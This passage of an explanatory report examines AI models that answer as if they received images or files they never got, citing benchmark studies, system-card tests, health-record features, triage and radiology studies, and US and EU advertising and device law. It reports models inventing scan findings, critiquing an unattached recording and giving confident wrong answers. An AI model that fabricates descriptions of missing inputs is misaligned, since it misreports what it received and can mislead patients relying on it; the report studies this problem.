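The three quarters of questions that B-Clean removed may include many that need an image, because models can guess correctly without one. On a question with five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a benchmark even if every question needed an image. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures and intend them only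 for comparing the models included.

The changes in ranking also mean less than they seem to. GPT-5.1 fell behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro by only 1.1 points on 428 questions, which could easily be chance.

The table is more useful as evidence that models do use images. GPT-5.1 got 48% of MMMU-Pro right without images, and B-Clean removed all of those questions. With images, it scored 67.1% on the questions that were left. It should have scored much lower than 48% if it had ignored the images, so they must have helped it answer many of these questions.

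On the cleaned version of MicroVQA, by contrast, the three models scored between 15% and 23%, about the same as random guessing. The remaining questions may be very hard, but these scores are no evidence that the models could use the microscope images to answer them. A model that understands college diagrams well may be of little use for microscopy, even though users upload both kinds of image with the same button.

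The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, a news report on the study, overstated the medical result in saying that the image "contributed almost nothing" on the most affected benchmarks. The image may have added almost nothing to the score, but a model that can answer a question from the text alone may still examine the image when it has one, as a doctor might guess a diagnosis from the symptoms and then confirm it on the scan. Asadi and colleagues explicitly don't claim that models never use images. Their study shows only that a correct and detailed answer is not evidence that the model received the image, but that matters to anyone relying on the answer.

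### When the image does arrive

A model could also receive an image and answer without using it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. They asked each question in several slightly different wordings, with and without the image.

If a model gave the same answer in much the same words with and without the image, the researchers labelled its answer with the image as mirage-like. If it objected when the image was missing, they labelled its answer with the image as genuine. For some questions, a small change of wording switched a model from describing a nonexistent image to objecting. Users therefore can't count on a model to object, even if it did the last time they asked something similar.

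The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to distinguish the two kinds of answer using the model's internal activity while it had the image. Ordinary probes had an accuracy of about 72% to 75% on matched pairs of radiology questions. Probes that used the difference between the two answers in a pair reached 96% or more. They did less well on some of the other benchmarks.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text, without representing any image. In the other, it builds false visual content internally and answers as if it had seen it. If they are right, removing the text clues from training questions would help only with the first kind.

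Their labels are less reliable than the 96% suggests. A model may give the same answer with and without an image because the image confirms what the text implied, and the researchers acknowledge that the label is only a proxy for what they want to measure. They leave testing whether the two kinds have different causes to future work.

### OpenAI's missing-image test

Before the Stanford study, OpenAI tested for this problem by removing every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 (the safety report that accompanies a new model), OpenAI reported that its older model o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI attributed the change to its training on impossible tasks, including requests with important content deleted.

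The improvement didn't last. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, the company ran a version of the test on the next two models:

| Model | Strict output requirements | Lenient output requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

A strict requirement is an instruction such as "Only output an integer", which doesn't allow a reply that the chart is missing. OpenAI attributed the increase to GPT-5.2 prioritizing such instructions over declining to answer. That explains part of the increase, but GPT-5.2 also did considerably worse than GPT-5.1 under the lenient requirements.

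Over the same period, OpenAI's estimate of how often its models were deceptive in real ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. Missing images may have had little effect on that figure because few conversations involved one.

OpenAI's 9% for GPT-5 is far below the rate of more than 60% that Asadi and colleagues found for a group of models that included it. Differences between the tests probably explain some of the gap. OpenAI asked only about charts, while Phantom-0 covers 20 categories. OpenAI tested the reasoning version of GPT-5 on a situation close to one it had been trained for, whereas Asadi and colleagues also ran the GPT models with reasoning turned off. And OpenAI counted only responses that it classified as deceptive, while Asadi and colleagues counted every response that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt.

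OpenAI's own rates for GPT-5.2, 54% and 88.8%, are in the same range as the Stanford rates, so there is little conflict left to explain for that model.

OpenAI's finding about strict instructions is also relevant to the benchmark scores in the Stanford study. For most of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues told models that they "MUST select exactly one answer". A model that picked an option without an image may have been following that instruction, so its choice alone doesn't show that it would fail to mention the missing image in an ordinary chat. Phantom-0 avoids this problem because its questions are open-ended.

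### Newer models

Anthropic's results suggest that its later models have improved. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for what it calls input hallucinations, in which a model misrepresents what it has received. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card, one part of the test used 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of them, compared with 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the earlier models.

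In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the new model was less likely than previous ones to "hallucinate inputs". Anthropic's results are not directly comparable with Phantom-0, because its tests covered other kinds of missing input as well as images.

The evidence for OpenAI's newer models is less direct. The vision tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and those it reported for GPT-6 Astra measure how safely the models handle forbidden requests that include an image. A model could get a perfect score on these tests and still describe an image it never received. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for more context in health conversations when information might be missing. A missing scan is an extreme example, but the finding concerns missing information in general.

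### How images go missing

The situation in these tests can arise in ordinary use, even if nobody would knowingly ask about an X-ray without sending it. Apps can remove images without the user doing anything wrong, as ChatGPT and Claude have done with the charts in some PDFs.

Uploads can also fail. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI reported in *File upload errors in ChatGPT* that some users were having trouble uploading files "or getting ChatGPT to read uploaded files". The second problem is more worrying because the upload may appear to have worked. In the notice, OpenAI didn't say how many users were affected, or whether they saw an error or got an answer anyway.

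People also forget to attach files. In *Improving Trust*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a musician describes working on a song with ChatGPT and sending the message "How's about this then?" before attaching the new recording. ChatGPT replied with a detailed critique of the new version, including its melody, production and vocal confidence. When the musician objected, it said it had responded as if the file were there. This is one user's account, and it concerns sound rather than images, but it shows how a conversation can make a missing file easy to overlook. The earlier discussion of the song gave ChatGPT plenty of material for a plausible critique. The musician asked OpenAI to have the software check for a missing file before the model answers.

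A failed upload may be harder for a model to detect than a forgotten one. When the user forgets to attach the image, the model receives a question with no sign of an attachment, as in the basic Phantom-0 test. But if the upload fails partway, the app may already have recorded an attachment and passed that information to the model. That would resemble the test with the false attachment count, in which the apps' safeguards seemed to stop working.

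## Uploading medical records and scans

In surveys cited in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026), about a third of American adults had used a chatbot for health questions in the past year, and 41% of those had uploaded personal medical information. That is roughly one adult in seven. People can upload medical files with the same attachment button they use for other documents, but since July 2026 ChatGPT has also had a section specifically for health data.

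### Health in ChatGPT

In January, OpenAI gave a limited group of users a separate space called ChatGPT Health. More than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it, so OpenAI dropped the separation. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the version that began rolling out on July 23 to users in the United States, including those on the free plan. People connect their accounts in a Health tab, and ChatGPT can then use the data in any conversation, for example to take a recent injury into account when planning a weekend.

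As of early December, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, users could connect Apple Health or Android's Health Connect, which collect readings from phones, watches and fitness apps. They could also connect the patient portals of supported American hospital systems, the clinic chain One Medical and the lab-testing company Function Health. OpenAI says the synced records include conditions, medications, lab results and visits. It doesn't mention scan images, so someone who wants ChatGPT to look at an MRI probably has to attach it like any other picture.

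OpenAI suggests using Health to compare a new lab result with earlier ones or summarize what has changed since the last appointment. It warns that Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and that ChatGPT can make mistakes. It also tells users to check important details against the original source, because a record may still list a medication they no longer take.

Connecting a record doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. ChatGPT draws on connected data when it is "relevant", and OpenAI tells users to type "@Health" if an answer seems to ignore their data. Some readings never reach the model, so someone who asks why their Oura ring gave them a low sleep score may be asking a model that has their hours of sleep but not the score.

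At launch, ChatGPT asked for permission by default before using connected records, so users could see that the model was about to receive them. The default is now "Allow low-risk actions". If that setting lets ChatGPT read records without asking, as its name suggests, many users will no longer see that request.

Anthropic launched a similar product, Claude for Healthcare, soon after ChatGPT Health, according to eMarketer's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*. PBS's *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot*, published while ChatGPT Health still had a waiting list, reported that some Claude users had comparable features and that both companies said their products were no substitute for professional care. OpenAI has since decided to include free accounts, which gives ChatGPT Health a much larger potential audience.

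### What a health tab implies

A general attachment button lets the user decide what to ask about a file, but in ChatGPT's Health tab, OpenAI has made some of those decisions. A user can tap a lab result and get an explanation without typing anything, and ChatGPT may send an update when a new record arrives or when it detects a trend. By offering to explain a lab result, OpenAI implies that the model can do so well enough to be useful.

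The wording around the feature strengthens the implied claim. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* called it "a dedicated experience" that would help people feel "informed, prepared, and confident". Market analysts went further in eMarketer's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to analyze user medical data*, writing that it turned the chatbot into a "data-driven clinical partner". Some users may understandably pay more attention to this wording than to the sentence about diagnosis and treatment.

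OpenAI trains its models specifically for health conversations, and hundreds of physicians help write test scenarios and grading rules. In July, OpenAI reported that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on its test of difficult health tasks. Physicians also tested the finished feature with connected data, but OpenAI gave no figures for those tests.

But a product made for one medical task can still do it badly. In *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, Seugling (2026) summarizes a study of ten consumer apps for detecting skin cancer, which researchers tested on photos of biopsied spots from 193 patients. The apps caught between 42% and 96% of the cancerous and precancerous spots and correctly cleared between 0% and 80% of the harmless ones. These apps were not chatbots, and testing ended in February 2025, but each one implied that it could tell a dangerous mole from a harmless one.

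No one knows whether a health tab raises people's expectations. The effect could be small for users who already trust ChatGPT with their symptoms, as with the "professional" label in Khadpe and colleagues' experiment.

### Judging how urgent a problem is

Health isn't meant for diagnosis, but OpenAI advertises its models' progress at recognizing when someone needs urgent care. Doctors and nurses call this *triage*. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the January version of Health on triage in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

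The researchers wrote two versions of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab values. They also varied details such as the patient's race and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

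In 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. The 64 responses covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so the 52% isn't an error rate for emergencies in general. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on strokes, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right.

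The added findings, which the researchers typed into the prompt, are the closest this study comes to an uploaded record. Including them raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly by preventing false alarms. Given only the symptoms of a mild sore throat, ChatGPT Health usually recommended seeing a doctor. When the prompt also included a negative strep test and a normal blood count, it recommended staying at home every time.

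The findings did not help in the emergencies, where errors rose from 47% to 56%, though that difference could be chance. In one scenario, where a patient described suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms. It appeared in none when the prompt also included normal lab results, which have no bearing on the danger. The banner also appeared inconsistently in other scenarios about suicide, so the lab results may not fully explain its absence. Still, a patient who connects a full medical record adds a lot of normal and irrelevant data to every question.

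OpenAI objected that the product is meant for a continuing conversation with follow-up questions, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency*. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the original scenarios to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied whether the message read as if a patient had written it and whether the model had to answer with a single letter. The table shows how often the models recommended something less urgent than the emergency department for the four emergency prompts.

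| | Model had to choose a letter | Model answered in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 20.8% | 50.0% |

All the answers behind the 50% figure were counted as "within 24–48 hours", but many were more urgent than that label suggests. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. A physician who reviewed a sample of these answers considered them safe, and also disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

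Fraile Navarro and colleagues make a good case that the 52% depends heavily on how researchers ask the question and score the answer. But they didn't test ChatGPT Health, and they acknowledge that changing the format may change the advice as well as its score. They also stopped each conversation after the model's first answer. About 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, so the score covers only the first part of an exchange.

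Other triage tests give more moderate results. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three models answered questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence* covered about 1,500 patients. ChatGPT-4o, an older model, agreed with the physicians' triage level in 76.1% of cases, compared with 53.1% for nurses and 47.0% for Grok 3. Users of two chatbots with similar text boxes could therefore get advice of very different quality.

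Individual mistakes attract more attention than such figures. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)*, a journalist described typing in symptoms and being wrongly told they were pregnant. This is one anecdote, and it involved no upload or connected record.

### Reading a connected record

Sayres and colleagues at Google tested whether a patient's record improves a model's answers. They matched 2,257 health questions with 1,945 real, anonymized records and had Gemini 3.0 Flash answer each question without the record, with a summary of about 270 words listing conditions and medications, and with the full clinical notes, which averaged almost 13,000 words.

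Records made the answers more helpful. Clinicians rated the answers to a sample of 95 questions on a scale from −1 to 1. The average helpfulness rating was 0.13 without a record, 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes. For example, a woman whose record showed a persistently fast heartbeat asked what a fast heartbeat means. The answer without her record explained the term, while the answer based on her record linked it to her weight loss and fatigue. Clinicians found no significant difference in safety or accuracy, partly because those ratings were already high without a record.

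The short summary was thus about as useful to the clinicians as notes nearly fifty times as long. Automated raters flagged mistakes about time in 5.7% of answers with the full notes and 2.8% with the summary. When one patient asked about a laboratory culture from November, the model connected it with an infection and antibiotics from August. In other cases it treated discontinued medications as current, which is the problem OpenAI warns its users about.

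The summary caused a different problem. When a patient asked about their mammogram results, the model with the summary invented some, while the model with the full notes answered that the record did not contain any. This resembles the invented X-rays in the previous section, but here the model had part of the patient's real record. A patient who saw their real medications correctly listed in the same answer would have little reason to doubt the mammogram results.

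ChatGPT could have the same problem, because it also works from a selection of "relevant" data, and a patient may have connected records from only one of several hospitals. But Google's test doesn't show how often this would happen, since it used a different model, plain text and single questions, and didn't cover watch readings or uploaded PDFs.

A model can also find the right facts and miss their significance. One answer about possible bronchitis noted that the patient had a history of blood clots and took a combined contraceptive pill, but clinicians complained that it didn't point out the danger of taking the pill with that history. Some of these failures look fixable. A second pass, in which software checked and revised flagged answers, removed 98% of the mistakes about time. However, the same kind of software judged the result, so clinicians might find more mistakes.

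### Reading a scan

General models have improved quickly on a test of reading scans called Radiology's Last Exam. When researchers at India's Ashoka University released it in September 2025, radiologists got 83% of the cases right, trainees 45% and the best model about 30%. Within three months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 57%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

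The second version has 200 cases and also asks for a confidence rating. A confident correct answer earns full points, an equally confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, compared with 758 for Claude Fable 5, the best of 16 models, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. The remaining gap was largely due to models answering when they should have said "I don't know", and several would have scored much better with fewer guesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may have narrowed the gap.

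Other comparisons favor the models, though results depend heavily on which model is used. On 94 cases involving ultrasound in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Gemini 3 Pro got between 72% and 74% right, while human respondents averaged 56.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only 49% on its first attempt. On exam questions in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 90% on X-rays, CT scans and ultrasound. GPT-5.2 scored 82% on CT but 72% on ultrasound.

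Asadi and colleagues showed that models can answer many exam questions with images from the text alone, so these questions may exaggerate how well a model reads images. In *Enhancing medical education with AI*, seven chatbots averaged 95.2% on radiology students' text questions and 64.5% on questions with images. The image questions may have been harder in other ways, but the 30-point gap suggests that how well a chatbot answers general medical questions is a poor guide to how well it reads a scan.

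Real patients' scans can be even harder. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave seven leading systems 32 cases from clinical practice, each with a feature known to mislead anyone who relies on familiar patterns. They concluded that the models "stop reading an image at the first finding". A model that does this might correctly report a fracture but overlook a tumor beside it. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so their results can't show how often this happens with ordinary scans.

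Models do better when they have a radiologist's report as well as the scan. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on real hospital cases, and they scored about as well as the ward's own doctors. But they were given both images and radiology reports, and most scored lower when the reports were in low resolution. Anthropic's models returned diagnoses for only the shortest 65% of the cases.

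This suggests that patients will usually do better to upload the radiologist's written report and ask what it means than to upload the scan. A CT or MRI scan consists of many images, so a patient who attaches a single screenshot may leave out the image that shows the problem. Futurism reported that when Elon Musk encouraged people to upload medical data to Grok, his company's chatbot, some who sent X-rays and PET scans got made-up diagnoses. Futurism didn't say how often Grok was right.

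### Solving a simulated case

The strongest evidence for AI diagnosis comes from a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

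The second result counters the objection that the system is good only at medical puzzles. Although the cases were simulated, a limitation mentioned in the headline of WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), the margins are far too large to dismiss. They show that an AI system can choose useful questions and tests and combine the answers into a correct diagnosis more often than these physicians could.

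Uploading a file to a chatbot differs from the simulation, in which the system could request a missing test and get the result. A chatbot can also ask for a test result, but the patient may not have it or may not understand the request. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) describes a study in which members of the public often failed to give chatbots enough information for a diagnosis, and small changes in what they emphasized frequently led to very different advice.

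The simulation also didn't depend on an upload arriving intact, so MAI-DxO couldn't lose half of a record that exceeded a context window, or answer from a summary with no sign that a fuller version existed. Published cases are about people who had something wrong with them, often something rare, but many people who upload a scan or a blood test are healthy. A chatbot therefore also has to recognize when nothing is wrong, which a high score on difficult diseases doesn't measure.

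MAI-DxO is a separate system from the consumer chatbots. Its results are good reason to think such chatbots could become excellent at diagnosis if companies built in the same persistent questioning, but users can't use those results to predict how well today's ChatGPT or Copilot will read a particular file.

### People with no doctor at hand

An AI model that makes mistakes when reading medical records may still be much better than no help at all. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Health sounds promising* is otherwise wary of the product but says it will appeal to people without easy access to medical care. If someone gets an abnormal blood result on a Friday evening and can't see a doctor for three weeks, their alternatives to ChatGPT are searching the web or worrying until the appointment.

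Some stories support this. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026) begins with Bethany Crystal, who woke from a nap with red spots all over her legs and credits the chatbot with lifesaving advice. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a 27-year-old with a rare muscle disease. After being turned down for a clinical trial, she uploaded years of medical records and asked ChatGPT Health to find another one. Like the false pregnancy, these cases can't show how often the advice is good, and people who never learned that their advice was bad can't report it.

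Removing the feature wouldn't stop people from asking ChatGPT about their health. More than 40 million people a day were already doing so when the January version appeared, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), and many were uploading test results. Using a version with physician-tested models and an up-to-date medication list is probably safer than uploading a photo of a lab report to an ordinary chat.

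The main reply is that patients can't tell which uploads the model reads well. An imperfect reader is most useful to someone who knows its weaknesses. The same assistant may explain a lab report accurately, confuse two dates in a long record and misread an ultrasound, and sound equally sure each time. The radiology test showed that the model's confidence is not a reliable guide. The law professor Glenn Cohen lists poor-quality advice among the risks of sharing full records, and says in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT* that asking a chatbot is not equivalent to getting a clinician's second opinion.

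People without a doctor are also the least able to catch errors. OpenAI sensibly encourages users to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider, but these people don't have one. They also have the fewest records to connect, because hospital portals contain records only for people who have received care there. Someone who hasn't seen a doctor in years can give the model little beyond symptoms, watch readings and perhaps a photo, so the gains that Sayres and colleagues measured from records would mostly go to other people.

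The strength of the access argument therefore depends on what is uploaded. It is strong for explaining a written report or preparing questions for an appointment, where models do well and a mistake will often be discovered later. It is much weaker for a photo of a mole or a scan that no radiologist has read, because false reassurance may lead someone to put off the care they need. These patients would benefit most from a model that flags images it can't read. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did this best in the radiology test, though it had neither the highest accuracy nor the highest overall score.

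## When the law treats a product feature as a claim

OpenAI says that Health in ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis, but it built the feature to explain lab results and look for trends. If someone relies on such an explanation and is harmed, a court may have to decide whether to give more weight to the disclaimer or to what the feature does. In the US, consumer protection law considers what a product leads people to believe, while medical device law considers what its maker intends it for.

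### The FTC's test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC's policy statement on deception (1983) condensed its earlier cases into three conditions:

1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead people.
2. Those people are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

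The FTC doesn't need to show that a practice actually deceived anyone. It restated its test for deception in a later policy statement, printed in the Federal Register (2016), which added that an advertisement's format can contribute to a misleading impression.

A company can make a claim expressly or by implication. "ChatGPT reads every page of your PDF" would be an express claim, and its meaning would come from the words themselves. To identify an implied claim, the FTC looks at the whole advertisement or transaction. For example, Listerine's label put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line about colds and sore throats, and the FTC concluded that the maker was claiming the mouthwash could prevent colds.

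A company may make a claim without using words. The FTC's 1983 statement quotes its earlier rule on cigarettes, under which the "nature, appearance, or intended use of a product" can create a false impression that the seller has to correct. The FTC also treats selling a product as implying that it is fit for the purpose it is sold for. An upload button is part of a chat assistant's appearance, so by this reasoning it could count as a claim that the model will receive the file.

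However, the FTC has been cautious about wordless claims. Its staff once accused sellers in Alaska of misleading customers with unmarked craft goods that customers supposedly thought Alaska Natives had made. The commissioners dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that customers believed this, and they would not infer it from the goods' appearance alone.

A case about an upload button could fail in the same way. The regulator would probably need a survey, an experiment or testimony from users, but none of the interface experiments described earlier compared the same model with and without the button. The commissioners said in the Alaskan case that the evidence need not be elaborate, and the same might be true here.

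### What a reasonable user would believe

The FTC considers the *net impression* that a product or advertisement makes on a reasonable consumer. That impression can be deceptive even if it misleads only a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers. If reasonable people could take a message in two ways and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one. But companies aren't liable for outlandish misreadings, such as the FTC's example of someone who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

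If an app accepts a 30-page contract, it seems reasonable to believe that the model receives it. OpenAI also accepts 3,000-page files, but it is less clear that a reasonable person would expect a model to take in a file of that length at once. Hardly anyone could infer from a paperclip icon alone that a model reads X-rays as well as a radiologist.

The surroundings can change this, because the FTC judges "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". A paperclip probably implies more to someone who has just seen an advertisement about managing their health with ChatGPT. If a company aims a product at seriously ill people, the FTC also asks how an ordinary person in that group would understand it.

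Materiality is probably the easiest condition to meet. The FTC generally presumes that information about health, safety or a product's central characteristics matters to consumers. It is more careful with implied claims than with express ones, but it accepts evidence that a product costs more with a feature as a sign that consumers care about the feature. AI companies have charged for better file handling. In June 2026, for instance, Enterprise was the only ChatGPT plan that passed the charts in a PDF to the model.

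The decision can also come after the purchase. One FTC complaint concerned Volkswagen's inaccurate instructions for installing oil filters, which would have mattered to people who already owned the car. Likewise, a subscriber who knew that the model had received only half of the pension report might read the other half herself.

The FTC is reluctant to sue over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because their sellers depend on repeat customers. Chat assistants are cheap and many people use them daily, but they can be hard to evaluate. Some WildChat users, for example, got invented summaries of web pages.

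### Evidence and fine print

A company that makes an objective claim also implies that it has evidence for the claim, so the FTC treats advertising claims without a reasonable basis as deceptive. Lawyers call the requirement to have this evidence *substantiation*. The evidence a company needs for an upload button depends on what the button implies.

If an upload button implies that the model receives whole documents, the company can check that claim against its own file-handling rules. Under OpenAI's June rules, the model did not always receive long documents in full. If the button also implies that the model can interpret charts or scans, the company needs test results on the kinds of images people upload. Ordinary benchmark scores might not be enough, since Asadi and colleagues found that models could answer many image questions without the image.

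The FTC's statement gives OpenAI little support for replying that its help pages describe many of these limits. Accurate text doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. In a case against the supermarket chain Giant Food, the FTC agreed with a finding that "very few if any" readers would bother to read the fine-print disclaimer. A help page is even further removed, because it is on a different website from the upload button.

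Qualifying text can work if people are bound to see it. The FTC accepted a contest advertisement with a possibly misleading headline because people had to read the text below it to enter. In 1976, a federal appeals court rejected the FTC's position that no wording could fix the slogan "Instant Tax Refund". A notice beside the thumbnail would probably help a company more than one on a help page, though it might not change what users do.

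### A detector that accepted any text

In April 2025, the FTC accused Workado, an Arizona company, of exaggerating what its AI detector could do. Workado advertised the detector, which estimated whether a person or an AI model had written a text, as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%, barely better than a coin flip. Workado had said it developed the detector using material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model was trained to classify only academic writing.

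Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The final order of August 2025 bars the company from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence.

Customers could paste any text into Workado's text box, but the FTC alleged that the model worked well on only one kind. An upload button that accepts microscope slides for a model that understands only college diagrams would create a similar problem. The FTC relied on Workado's marketing claims, not on the text box. If Workado had offered the box without any accuracy figures, the FTC would have had to argue that the box itself implied a useful level of accuracy.

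### Intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the legal definition of a device, which covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" and products intended for treatment or prevention.

Under the FDA's regulation 21 CFR 801.4, a product's intended use depends on the company's "objective intent". The FDA can infer this from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A button or menu could therefore be evidence of a medical purpose, even if the company says it intends none.

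In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports medical decisions from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026). Software intended to "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image" fails the first. The other three require the software to work with medical information, support a health professional's decision and let the professional check the basis for its recommendations.

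The FDA issued its current guidance on these criteria on January 6, 2026, replacing a 2022 version, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA relaxed its interpretation of the criterion about recommendations, according to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*. It did not relax the rule on images. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, told Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that "any device that analyzes images directly" still counts as a device.

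Software for patients can be regulated even if it doesn't use images. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* page, the agency's existing policies still apply to device software intended for patients or caregivers. CITI Program, a training provider, describes decision support for patients as "generally device territory".

A chatbot that fails these criteria still isn't necessarily a medical device, because the exclusion matters only for software that would otherwise meet the definition. A chatbot company can argue that its product doesn't meet it.

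### The general-purpose defence

People upload photos of moles to ChatGPT, but they use the same button for menus and maths homework. OpenAI could argue that it intends the button for files in general, and that the button is no more a medical device than a phone camera that a customer uses to photograph a rash. The FDA accepts a version of this argument in its guidance on mobile apps, under which an app that turns a phone into a magnifying glass is not a medical device unless its maker intends it for medical purposes. Without a rule like this, the FDA could have to consider almost any product that accepts pictures.

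The defence is much weaker for ChatGPT's Health tab, since OpenAI can hardly say that the tab has no health purpose. The company can still argue that informing people about their health is different from diagnosing them, and the uses it suggests for the tab fit that argument.

The disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment also helps OpenAI. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* advises companies that "intended use and marketing still drive risk" and that wellness products should avoid claims that imply diagnosis. But under an objective test, the disclaimer is only one piece of evidence. If ChatGPT tells a user that their falling blood count suggests anemia, the FDA could reasonably see that as close to a diagnosis despite the disclaimer, though lawyers could disagree about when explaining a result becomes diagnosing.

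The rule on images also doesn't suit these products well. People who want an opinion on a scan or a mole will probably attach it with the ordinary upload button, which is the hardest feature to argue has a medical purpose. Device law may therefore offer the least protection for some of the riskiest uploads.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Because the definition doesn't mention design, a company that consistently describes its chatbot as general-purpose is in a stronger position than under the American rule, but an advertisement showing someone uploading an X-ray would weaken that position.

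The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices is closer to the FTC's test. Under the directive, a company can mislead people through a product's "overall presentation" even if every statement is correct. The presentation must be likely to deceive the average consumer about something like the product's fitness for purpose or expected results, and likely to affect a decision about the product. An upload button could in principle fall under this rule. A case might also be easier to bring than in the US, because national courts are to judge for themselves how the average consumer would react, so they may not need a survey.

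### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California has treated the name of a feature as a misleading claim about what the feature could do. Tesla sold driver-assistance software as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", though its cars could not drive autonomously. In November 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, filed accusations against Tesla over the names. The DMV also objected to a description of trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

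Tesla argued that the First Amendment protected the names and that the DMV had implicitly approved them, having known about them since 2014 and 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Tesla's lawyers also pointed to numerous disclosures that drivers had to supervise the system, and said that "capability" meant what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). The judge let the case proceed so that the DMV could present its evidence.

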